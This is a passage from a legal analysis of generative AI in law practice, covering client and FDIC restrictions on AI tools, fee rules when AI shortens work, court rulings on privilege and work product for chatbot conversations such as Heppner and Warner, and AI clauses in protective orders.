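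The FDIC's definitions will cause trouble. The agency describes an open environment as one whose models, training data and code are "publicly available for anyone to use, modify, and distribute", and its examples include ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. The code and training data behind ChatGPT and Claude are not public. A firm can download LLaMA and run it on its own machine, in which case the client's data stays there. The agency seems to have confused open-source software with tools that expose what users enter.

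A "closed environment" is one in which user data never leaves the organization's firewalls. This definition is better read in light of its stated purpose, which is to keep client information from unauthorized people inside and outside the firm. Read literally, it would exclude almost every enterprise tool, because providers normally run these tools on their own or rented servers. But the FDIC also advises firms to get evidence from their technology vendors that a product qualifies, which would make little sense if no vendor-hosted product could. A firm with an enterprise contract would still be wise to describe the tool in its notice and ask the FDIC to confirm in writing that the firm may use it.

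### A client may forbid what the ethics rules allow

Comment 18 to Rule 1.6 lets a client require "special security measures not required by this Rule", so the duty of reasonable efforts is only a minimum. In Illinois or Washington, a lawyer with a well-drafted enterprise contract may be able to use an AI tool without the client's informed consent. But if the client's guidelines prohibit putting its data into generative AI, she is not allowed to do so, however safe the tool is.

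Breaking such a term can be an ethical violation as well as a breach of contract. Under another comment to the rule, a client's instructions can limit implied authorization, so a lawyer can no longer rely on it once the client says no. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), which presented California's new AI guidance to the State Bar's trustees, a lawyer must follow client guidelines that restrict the use of AI.

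A client can raise the standard with one sentence in its guidelines, but lowering it requires informed consent. A general clause welcoming new technology is not enough because it does not explain any risk.

The difference between a standard and a fixed term matters most for software that the whole firm uses. In the Illinois ARDC's example of an office platform with built-in AI, a lawyer weighing the factors in Comment 18 might decide that the information is highly sensitive but that an opt-out for each client would be too difficult and too damaging to her work. She could then spend more on safeguards and insist on something close to an enterprise-grade tool. That would probably satisfy a duty to make reasonable efforts, but not a contract that bars client data from all generative AI systems, because the ban applies regardless of those factors. She would have to negotiate an exception, keep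 that client's files on a separate system or decline the work.

A ban on all "AI" creates the same problem on a larger scale. Mohebbi and Brewer note that many legal research and document review systems already contain some AI, even if nobody labels it that way. A client that writes "no AI" probably means chatbots, and a court looking for the parties' intention might well agree, but a firm that relied on that reading would be taking a risk. A client would do better to name its specific concerns, such as training on inputs, long data retention or drafts that no lawyer has checked.

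### What clients want

Surveys suggest that few clients ban AI outright. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* reports on a 2025 survey of 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries. About 1% of their organizations prohibited outside lawyers from using generative AI, about a fifth encouraged or required it, and 80% did none of these. That 80% may include clients who allow AI on conditions, since the survey asked only about encouraging, requiring and prohibiting it.

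Support is much wider than those figures imply. *Norton Rose Fulbright's 21st Annual Litigation Trends Survey* (General Counsel News) puts support for outside lawyers' use of AI at 78%, up from 73% a year earlier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026), the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright polled more than 400 US in-house lawyers in September 2025, and one of its partners said that some of them wanted their outside lawyers to stay away from AI. An earlier Thomson Reuters survey of 1,700 professionals found 59% of corporate law departments in favor, according to The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal professionals using Gen AI jumps sharply over past year*.

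Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026) reports that 82% of the 468 general counsel and senior legal leaders surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG expected their law firms to track and share their use of AI on client matters. Because the figure covers disclosure rather than permission, it does not show how many clients require consent. The expectation of disclosure contrasts with Everlaw's finding that 59% did not know whether their firms were using generative AI on their matters.

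Everlaw and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools to lawyers, so they have an interest in the results. Thomson Reuters also screened its 2026 respondents for familiarity with AI, which probably makes them keener on AI than most. Still, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), based on 1,514 respondents in 27 countries, shows that law firms receive conflicting messages. Among law firm respondents, 41% had heard from some clients that they should use AI and from others that they should not. Fewer than 20% of corporate clients required AI use through guidelines or requests for proposals.

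A firm can usually comply with two clients' conflicting terms by setting different rules for each client's files. It has to record every client's terms, provide only the permitted tools on each matter and train its staff to recognize which rules apply. This costs money, and clients will regard the expense as overhead. The approach fails if the AI is built into software that everyone at the firm uses, or if a tool learns from one client's documents and helps draft another's.

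Clients' informal encouragement of AI adds to the confusion because it does not necessarily change the written terms. The FDIC, for example, waives a requirement only in writing, so a firm that relied on a phone call would still be in breach. Of the clients in Everlaw's survey who encouraged or required AI, 65% had done so in informal communications and only 22% in their guidelines. Among companies with revenue of at least $10 billion, the share using guidelines was 39%.

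### A ten-hour task that now takes three

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour for a research memo that used to take 10 hours. If AI cuts the work to three hours, including the time she spends writing prompts and checking the result, the fee at her normal rate falls from $4,000 to $1,200.

Model Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees and lists factors for judging them, including the time and labor required, the skill needed, the usual local fee and the results obtained. If the client has agreed to pay by the hour, the lawyer may bill only for time actually worked. The ABA settled this principle in a 1993 ethics opinion, under which a lawyer who reuses old research may not bill again for the hours it originally took. Its Formal Opinion 512 applies the same principle to AI, so a lawyer may charge for the time she spends entering information and reviewing the AI's draft. Florida's bar warns against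 inflated claims of time, and North Carolina's 2024 opinion forbids billing three hours for work that took one. California's guidance and Virginia's opinion also limit hourly bills to actual time.

Opinions differ on flat fees. If the lawyer quotes $4,000 for the memo and finishes in three hours, she earns about $1,333 an hour. The ABA committee thought that charging the same flat fee with AI as without it may be unreasonable if the tool makes the work much faster. Under this reading, she has to justify the extra $2,800 by something other than time.

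The Supreme Court of Virginia approved the state bar's proposed *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) on November 24, 2025, with immediate effect. The court's approval gives it more weight than the usual advisory opinion. Under the opinion, charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable", and time spent should not be the main factor in judging the fee. The lawyer may need more skill to know when to use the tool and how to catch its errors, and the client gets the same value from the work as before. But the lawyer must adequately explain the basis of the fee, which could matter more when her hours have fallen sharply.

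The Daily Record (2025) says the Virginia opinion differs from the ABA's. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a fee that "may" be unreasonable is not automatically unreasonable. Both opinions require a lawyer to weigh all the factors, but they disagree about how much the saved time should count. Virginia's argument from skill is convincing for a hard question, where an experienced lawyer might spend the three hours finding a mistake that a novice would miss, but weak for a routine document that the AI system gets right the first time. Virginia's rule also counts the customary local fee, and the opinion acknowledges that the market rate may fall as lawyers become more efficient. Once other firms charge $2,000 for such a memo, $4,000 will be harder to defend even in Virginia.

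In New York, the rule prohibits an "excessive" fee, meaning one that would leave a reasonable lawyer with a definite and firm conviction that it is too high. A $4,000 flat fee probably passes that test while other firms still charge about that much. The New York State Bar Association included a separate guideline on fees and expenses in the document it approved in October 2026, but its guidelines cannot change the test in the rule. In its 2024 report on AI, the association had also raised the opposite possibility, that failing to use an efficient tool could count against a fee. A lawyer who still spent 10 hours on the memo and billed $4,000 might then have to justify the fee.

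California's 2026 guidance allows flat fees and suggests that lawyers build the time savings into competitive rates. That points to a price between $1,200 and $4,000, set by the market. The fee agreement should make clear how much AI affects the rates.

In California, a general subscription to an AI tool is typically overhead, so the lawyer absorbs it. She may pass on a fee for a specialized tool used on the matter if the fee agreement discloses such charges and she bills only the actual cost. She needs the client's informed written consent to add a profit. If the tool charged $90 for this memo, an hourly client who had agreed to such charges would pay $1,290 instead of $1,200. The University of California would still pay $1,200, because its billing guidelines disallow the expense even where the bar permits it.

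Client guidelines also limit how far a firm can make up the lost income. The FDIC generally locks a firm's rates for the life of the agreement, and the University of California does not accept unilateral increases, so the lawyer could not simply raise her rate to $1,333. The university also does not pay for training time, which would probably include learning to use an AI tool. But the FDIC will consider flat-rate proposals, and a firm that expects AI to reduce its hours has good reason to propose one.

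In Everlaw's survey, 59% of clients had noticed no savings from their outside lawyers' use of generative AI, and 58% of those blamed firms for not adjusting their prices. *The Transparency Gap*, an article in the Association of Corporate Counsel's magazine, ACC Docket, advises in-house lawyers to put AI terms in their guidelines and insist that fees reflect the time AI saves. They may first have to ask whether their outside lawyers used AI. In a Bloomberg Law survey of 760 practitioners, reported in Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Law Survey Finds AI Disclosure Gaps* (2026), four in 10 law firm respondents said their firms did not disclose lawyers' use of AI on client bills.

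## Legal privilege: United States v. Heppner and Warner v. Gilbarco

Confidentiality rules and client guidelines bind lawyers, but clients also use chatbots, often without telling their lawyers. When someone in a lawsuit or criminal investigation has discussed the case with an AI system, the other side may want to read the conversation. US courts decide whether it can by applying attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which both long predate chatbots. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on such conversations. Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, while Anthony Patti in Michigan held that a plaintiff did not have to hand over her ChatGPT exchanges.

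### What each protection covers and how a person loses it

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and their attorney that they intend to be confidential and keep that way, and whose purpose is to get or give legal advice. Judges read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court, so it covers much less than a lawyer's duty of confidentiality under Rule 1.6.

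Work-product protection comes from *Hickman v. Taylor*, a 1947 Supreme Court case, and covers material prepared for litigation. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) extends it to documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so under the rule's wording a party can create work product without a lawyer. An opponent can obtain factual work product by showing substantial need and undue hardship in finding the facts another way. Opponents can almost never obtain opinion work product, meaning mental impressions and legal theories.

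The privilege is also easier to waive, or lose by disclosure, than work-product protection. Almost any voluntary disclosure to an outsider can waive the privilege, as Borden explains in *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026), a law firm's memorandum to clients. Work-product protection ends only if the material goes to an adversary or somewhere that makes an adversary substantially more likely to get it. A client who shows a neighbor her lawyer's letter has probably lost the privilege in it, but if she shows the neighbor her own notes for trial, they probably remain protected unless the neighbor is friendly with the other side.

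### Heppner's 31 documents

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used the publicly available version of Claude to write reports on his defense strategy and possible factual and legal arguments. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

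The lawyers argued that Heppner had given Claude information he learned from them, that he had made the documents in order to talk to them, and that he had later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* reports that the prosecutors asked for a ruling on February 6 and that the defense filed no written response before the hearing four days later. Rakoff ruled at the hearing. The ABA Journal quotes him as saying, "I'm not seeing remotely any basis for any claim of attorney-client privilege."

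In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gave his full reasons a week later, on February 17. He believed he was the first judge in the country to face the question, and he found that the documents failed to meet at least two of the three conditions for privilege, and perhaps all three.

Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim, because a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is like using an online word processor, not communicating with anyone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a text privileged either. He added that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", which for attorney-client privilege means one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. He took the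 phrase from Ira Robbins, a law professor who opposes creating a privilege for AI conversations.

**Confidentiality.** A client's confidential notes for a meeting with a lawyer can be privileged even if the client has not yet sent them to anyone. Heppner's reports would closely resemble such notes if Claude were only a word processor, but Rakoff distinguished them because Heppner had first shared their equivalent with a third party. As Rakoff read the February 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained Claude on them, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff therefore concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

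In a footnote, Rakoff applied the same reasoning to whatever Heppner had learned from his lawyers. Even if that information was privileged at first, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

Rakoff called whether Heppner had sought legal advice a closer question, because the defense said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to his lawyers. But since Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff thought the issue was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked it, Claude answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion. A chatbot's answer to a prosecutor is little evidence of what a different user wanted from it, and a man who prepares an analysis to discuss with his lawyers is plausibly seeking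 legal advice from them.

Rakoff also held that Heppner could not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards, because sharing an unprivileged document with a lawyer does not make it privileged.

### If counsel had directed the work

Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision that extended the privilege to an accountant working for a law firm. Lawyers have since relied on it to bring in translators, forensic consultants and the companies that host documents for lawsuits.

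The remark is tentative, and Rakoff did not need it to decide the case. He did not explain whether the privacy policy would still have defeated confidentiality. An accountant working under *Kovel* keeps the client's secrets, but a lawyer's instruction to the client does not change what Anthropic may do with a consumer's data. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore identifies the best candidate for protection as an enterprise tool that counsel deploys or directs, under a contract that bars training on inputs, promises confidentiality and limits retention.

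Better contract terms with an AI vendor are not enough to secure privilege if no lawyer is involved. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* points out that an employee who asks the company's enterprise chatbot a legal question is still not talking to an attorney, and the chatbot still disclaims giving legal advice. Two of Rakoff's three grounds for denying privilege would apply whatever terms the company had negotiated.

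### Why the documents were not work product either

Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation, but denied work-product protection because they were not prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" and did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. The defense conceded that the documents affected its strategy later but did not reflect it when Heppner made them. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space in which to think, and does not cover a client working alone.

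One of the two authorities the defense relied on was a rule of criminal procedure that lets a defendant who has to share evidence before trial keep back reports he made for his own defense. Rakoff found that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant and prosecutors had never requested them through pretrial exchange. Heppner might therefore have been able to withhold the same reports if the government had asked for them instead of seizing them.

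The other was *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil case in which a magistrate judge in Rakoff's court let a plaintiff withhold messages to a lawyer who later became her husband. She did not have to show that an attorney had directed the work. Rakoff was not bound by the decision and disagreed with it.

McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the judge's work-product ruling surprising, but not his privilege ruling.

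### Warner's "thought process"

Sohyon Warner, representing herself, sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. Gilbarco and its co-defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of outside AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she replied that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text, and that the defendants "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process".

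Magistrate Judge Patti refused the demand on several independent grounds. He found the information irrelevant to the claims and, even if slightly relevant, not worth the burden of producing it. He also held that it was protected work product because Warner had prepared it for the litigation, and he did not require her to log the withheld material. The defendants argued that she had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026), Patti answered that she could waive it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one.

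In the sentence later judges have quoted most, Patti then described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", even if people may be administering them behind the scenes. He added that the defendants' theory would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". He finished by telling them that their "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate", which eDiscovery Today quoted in the headline of *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI Needs to Abate, Court Rules* (2026).

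He did not rule on attorney-client privilege, and a litigant without an attorney would have had little to claim.

### How far the two rulings agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are considered separately. Sharing information with an outsider can defeat privilege, but work-product protection is generally waived only by disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Anthropic was an outsider to Heppner's relationship with his lawyers but not his adversary, and OpenAI was not Warner's adversary. A judge could therefore agree with Rakoff that a conversation with a public chatbot is not privileged, and with Patti that using the chatbot does not waive work-product protection. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a split over whether using public AI tools waives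 that protection, but Rakoff did not reach the question because he held that there was no work product.

The outcomes also differ partly because Warner represented herself. Even if work product protects only the advocate's thinking, as Rakoff believed, Warner was the advocate, so her drafts qualified. Heppner had lawyers, and his reports recorded his thinking, not theirs. A Colorado magistrate judge relied on this distinction in March 2026 when she followed Patti in *Morgan v. V2X*.

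She also distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case, to which the civil rule does not apply. That distinction is less secure, because Rakoff reasoned from the general purpose of the doctrine and made a point of rejecting *Shih*, a civil decision. If he is right about the purpose, a company director who is being sued and makes private notes about the case without her lawyer's instructions has no protection for them, whether or not she used AI. But Rule 26(b)(3) expressly covers documents prepared by a party, and a judge should not use a rule's purpose to exclude someone its text includes. The critics therefore have the better argument in civil cases.

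The judges also disagree about what an AI service is. Rakoff rejected the comparison with ordinary software and wrote that Heppner had shared information with Claude and Anthropic as he might have with any third party. Patti acknowledged that administrators might exist in the background but decided that they did not matter. In *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that defended Heppner, overstates the agreement between the decisions by arguing that both treat AI as a tool and that protection depends on the legal mind using it.

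Neither judge needed to make such a broad statement. Rakoff had already rejected the privilege claim because Claude is not an attorney, and Patti could have rejected waiver simply because OpenAI was not Warner's adversary. A later court could therefore accept both results while setting aside the statements that conflict most directly.

### Rulings since February 2026

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions on AI and these protections in roughly four months, all by trial-level judges. Most favor protecting a litigant's preparation for the case. In *Tym v. Cerno*, a court adopted the Colorado judge's reasoning "at this time and for this case only". In *Assini v. Hayward*, the opponent of a self-represented defendant subpoenaed OpenAI for the defendant's ChatGPT account, and the court quashed the subpoena. That ruling matters to the waiver test because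 a chat stored on a provider's servers is much less likely to reach an adversary if courts block such subpoenas.

The most direct challenge to Rakoff's approach is a Texas ruling. Kris Tate, who is not a lawyer, used ChatGPT to work through a commercial dispute between Tate Group Automotive and Legacy Automotive Capital. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and ruled on June 3, 2026, that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in anticipation of litigation can be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He protected most of the conversations. Self-representation, which could explain Warner, does not explain this ruling, because the party was a company and companies generally cannot represent themselves in court. The Texas Lawbook attributes the difference to the two courts'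 readings of their own work-product rules. Dorfman applied the Texas rule, which is broad, so his decision shows that other readings than Rakoff's are possible but does not prove Rakoff wrong under federal law.

Protection for the conversation does not extend to every fact about it. Dorfman ordered the company to list, by the page numbers stamped on them, all the documents from the other side that had gone into ChatGPT. Other courts have set further limits:

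- In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered an expert witness's prompts produced, because the other side is entitled to examine how an expert reached her conclusions. She had used AI to narrow the defendants' documents down to the set she worked with.
- In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath, and claimed attorney-client privilege when they asked whether she was feeding it their questions. The court barred the practice and reminded her that there is no such privilege without an attorney.
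- In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case, music publishers planned to have witnesses testify that ordinary prompts had produced infringing text. Because they relied on that investigation, the court made them hand over all the prompts and outputs their investigators and witnesses had used, including the unsuccessful ones. It still protected prompts that the lawyers had written and never shared with a testifying witness.

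Lawyers' own prompts have received the strongest protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court treated them as opinion work product because the way a lawyer questions a model shows what she is looking for.

No federal appeals court had ruled on the central questions by July 31, 2026, when Borden reviewed the cases. A jury convicted Heppner of fraud and other charges on May 7, and the court scheduled his sentencing for October 7, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's updated case page, *U.S. v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). Federal defendants normally cannot appeal until they are sentenced. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, whose earlier decisions Rakoff relied on for his view of work product. Its judges could avoid the central questions if they thought the documents had made no difference to the verdict.

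### The comparison with email and cloud storage

Critics of *Heppner* most often object that its reasoning on confidentiality would remove the privilege from documents and emails in ordinary office software. eDiscovery Today's *Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026) argues that any document in Google Drive and any email sent through Outlook would lose its protection, because those providers also reserve rights to process and disclose data. It cites the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R, under which lawyers may use cloud services if they take reasonable precautions, and a New Jersey case, *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, in which an employee kept the privilege in emails to her lawyer. Lawfare also criticizes Rakoff for treating the privacy policy as decisive when courts already had a test for privileged documents in the cloud that considers the vendor's precautions.

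These authorities are less help than they appear. Opinion 477R is about a lawyer's professional duty, and a lawyer can satisfy that duty and still lose an argument about evidence. In *Stengart*, the employee had used a personal email account on her employer's laptop, so the main dispute was over the employer's computer policy rather than the email provider's terms. Rakoff also did not treat the privacy policy as deciding the whole issue, since he thought the absence of an attorney was enough to defeat the privilege claim.

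Whatever the terms of service, an email to a lawyer also differs from Heppner's chats because it passes between client and attorney, usually for legal advice. It therefore usually meets two of the three conditions for privilege, and only its confidentiality could be in doubt. Heppner's chats failed the first condition because they were not with an attorney. The prediction that Outlook users will lose their privilege does not follow from the result in his case.

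The footnote is harder to defend. In it, Rakoff assumed that Heppner had received privileged information from his lawyers, and held that he lost the privilege by entering it into Claude. That holding rested entirely on confidentiality, so the comparison with cloud storage is much closer. A client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot for a plain-English summary is in the same position, and it is difficult to see why she should lose a privilege she would have kept by saving the letter to an online drive whose provider has similar rights.

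One possible answer is that a chatbot takes part in the conversation, whereas a storage service only holds a file. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff on this ground in reply to two critics, one of them Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association. The point helps to explain why Heppner's reports were not just notes to himself, but it does less to show that they were not confidential. Translation software writes back too, and whether a program does so has little to do with who can read the text. Confidentiality depends more on whether the provider's staff may read the conversation, whether the provider trains on it and when the provider may pass it on.

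Those questions can distinguish a consumer chatbot from email only if someone compares the actual terms. Fox Rothschild's *Privilege or Work Product?* notes that Gmail's terms also give Google broad rights over users' content, similar in some respects to the rights Rakoff relied on. It finds reasons in existing case law to doubt that email users will lose their privilege, but adds that at least one federal court has directly raised the question. Rakoff had little occasion to make this comparison because he had no written opposition before the hearing. He did not discuss which Claude plan Heppner had, whether Heppner had changed any settings, or how often Anthropic disclosed users' conversations in practice. A court with a fuller record could reasonably reach a different conclusion about confidentiality and still deny the privilege because no lawyer was involved.

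### The UK tribunal's comments on "open" tools

British judges have gone further than Rakoff, though in passing. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (dated November 17, 2025, but with a 2026 citation; "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant), an immigration case, three Upper Tribunal judges dealt with lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Tahir Mohammed, told the judges that he had also put emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarize.

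The judges responded that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They warned that this might justify referring a lawyer to the professional regulator, and should in any event be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They added that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarize documents without these risks.

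ChatGPT is not open-source software, and conversations with it are not published on the internet. The judges seem to have meant a tool whose provider may reuse what people enter, and the FDIC's definition of an "open environment" contains much the same confusion. The mistake matters legally because a document in the public domain can no longer be treated as confidential, but if one company holds a copy under a privacy policy, a court still has to ask what the company may do with it, as Rakoff did.

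The remarks also carry limited authority. Nobody in the case claimed privilege or tried to obtain the documents, and the decision letters could hardly have been privileged, since they came from the Home Office, the opposing party. Mohammed's emails explaining those letters to clients are a better example of material that might be privileged. Osborne Clarke describes the decision as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools. Carter Camerons' *The Court Gave Privilege and the Court Has Taken Privilege Away* calls it the test case, which overstates its importance, since no party had disputed the point. But the judges were following official guidance from October 2025, in which the judiciary told its own members to regard anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world".

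British lawyers would be unwise to ignore the warning, which carries a threat of referral. They should be more cautious about relying on the reassurance about Copilot, because Microsoft uses that name for both consumer and business versions.

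## Protective orders and sealed court records

A protective order limits what a party may do with material it receives from the other side, whereas privilege and work-product protection let a party withhold its own material. Before trial in a US lawsuit, the parties exchange documents in a process called discovery. These documents can include trade secrets, personnel files and medical records. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can restrict how they are used. The parties often agree on the order's wording and ask the judge to sign it.

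### Who may see a confidential document

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022) dates from a few months before ChatGPT's release. A party that receives documents marked confidential may use them only for the lawsuit. It may show them only to its outside lawyers and their staff, its own officers and employees, experts, the court and its personnel, court reporters, jury consultants, "Professional Vendors", witnesses giving testimony, and anyone who wrote or already had the document. Most people outside the court must first sign a form agreeing to follow the order.

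AI systems are not on the list. The order defines an expert as a "person", so the closest category is professional vendors, whose services include translation and "organizing, storing, or retrieving data in any form or medium". An AI company whose software summarizes testimony provides a similar service. But a vendor has to sign the form, and according to *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026), most commercial AI providers will not agree to be bound by an individual case's order.

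A lawyer could argue that an AI tool does not receive documents any more than a word processor does, so entering a confidential file discloses it to nobody. Judge Patti took a similar view of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, although he was ruling on work product. The argument works for an AI model that runs on the lawyer's own computer. It is much weaker for a consumer chatbot, because the provider's staff may be able to read what users enter, and the model protective order also requires parties to store documents where only authorized people can reach them.

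Under the old wording, uploading protected documents to a consumer chatbot probably breaches the order, and uploading them to an enterprise tool might. *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange, 2026) warned Texas lawyers in October that uploading such documents to an AI tool may count as disclosure to a third party. Bush notes that most orders from before mid-2025 do not mention AI and that few courts have tested the argument.

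### Why judges rewrote the orders

Judges have mostly avoided the question by adding a clause on AI to the protective order. They can do this because a protective order, unlike a private contract, remains under the court's control, and anyone may ask the judge to change it. A new clause is also fairer, since people should know what an order forbids before a judge can punish them for disobeying it.

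Early protective-order clauses on AI were blanket bans. In July 2025 a Minnesota federal court barred the parties in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* from putting confidential data into any generative AI platform, including secure enterprise tools. That October the court in Warner's case barred uploads of protected material to any AI platform, according to Favro's *A New eDiscovery Frontier*. Warner later succeeded in withholding her ChatGPT exchanges from her former employer, but the order barred her from putting the employer's protected documents into ChatGPT.

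Other courts made the ban conditional. Orders in two criminal cases in western Washington bar anyone from loading protected material into an AI tool if an outsider who has not agreed to the order keeps rights in the data. The agreed order in *Pujas v. BDO USA*, quoted in EDRM (2026), requires either written consent from the party that produced the document or a court order.

Judge Kang of the Northern District of California refused to edit his district's model protective order in *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 cases about harm from video games. He instead applied the AI section of his own standing order, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order* (2026). A commentator for EDRM, an e-discovery organization, thought he had applied the model order too strictly. The standing order still gave the parties a specific rule on AI.

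### Morgan v. V2X

The most thorough explanation of such a clause is in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, which Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado decided on March 30, 2026. Archie Morgan, who represented himself, had sued V2X for discrimination and retaliation. The company wanted to add AI restrictions to the protective order and to know which AI tool he was using. Morgan complained that V2X was withholding an insurance policy to make him agree, and that its own law firm used AI. V2X then handed over the policy but asked the court to order both the restrictions and the disclosure. Morgan accepted that the order needed an AI clause, but refused to name his tool because he considered his choice of software work product.

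Dominguez Braswell held that Morgan could claim work-product protection for his use of AI. She found no basis in the text of Rule 26(b)(3) for requiring a lawyer's involvement, and the drafters had amended the rule in 1970 specifically to reach beyond lawyers' papers. Such a requirement would also further disadvantage people who have no lawyer. Using a public chatbot did not waive the protection, because an adversary was very unlikely to get the material without a court's help. Bittner reports in *Before You Prompt* that the New York court that blocked a subpoena to OpenAI in *Assini v. Hayward* found her decision persuasive.

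She also thought it reasonable to expect some privacy in a conversation with a chatbot. She reasoned from Fourth Amendment cases that people do not give up all privacy by using Gmail, and said the case for privacy is arguably stronger for chatbots because companies design them to invite candor. The second point is less convincing. If people confide in chatbots without understanding what happens to the data, as the research she cited suggests, their expectation of privacy may be mistaken. She did not need the point, since the waiver test was enough.

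The protection did not cover the name of the tool. Morgan had to show that naming it would reveal his strategy, but he only asserted this. He also appeared to have already put confidential information into an AI system, so V2X was entitled to know which one. The judge gave him 10 days to name every AI platform he had used with the company's confidential documents, and gave V2X another 10 days to say whether it wanted further relief.

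A court can accept that chatbot conversations can be private and still keep confidential documents out of mainstream chatbots. Morgan's notes lose protection if sharing them makes V2X likely to get them, whereas the protective order keeps V2X's documents from everyone else. An AI company can therefore be an outsider under the order even if giving it Morgan's notes doesn't waive their protection.

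### The minimum terms for an AI tool

Dominguez Braswell rejected both sides' drafts. Morgan's would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not let the provider train on the data or have its staff review it. She thought this dealt mainly with unauthorized access and too little with the particular risks of public AI. She preferred V2X's draft but found it over-engineered, apparently to fit the company's own contracts with AI providers. Her own clause allows confidential information into an AI tool only if the provider's contract does three things:

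- It prohibits the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model".
- It prohibits disclosure of inputs to third parties, except where this is essential to delivering the service. Those third parties must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
- It lets the user remove or delete all confidential information on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written proof of these terms.

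The first condition in the new wording could be read to bar the provider from storing inputs at all, or only from storing them for training. The narrower reading is better, because a right to have data deleted would be almost pointless if the provider could never keep any. The clause also fits downloaded models badly. When a litigant runs one on her own computer, no provider receives anything and there may be no contract containing these promises, so the clause, read literally, would prohibit what may be the safest option.

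A June 2026 New York order in *Velez v. OnePlus* avoids the second problem by expressly permitting self-hosted models, as Nelson Mullins' *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) explains. The order also treats possible review by the provider's staff as one sign of a prohibited public platform. Morgan had proposed banning tools with such review, but the Colorado clause does not include that ban.

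### Jeffries and documents that are not confidential

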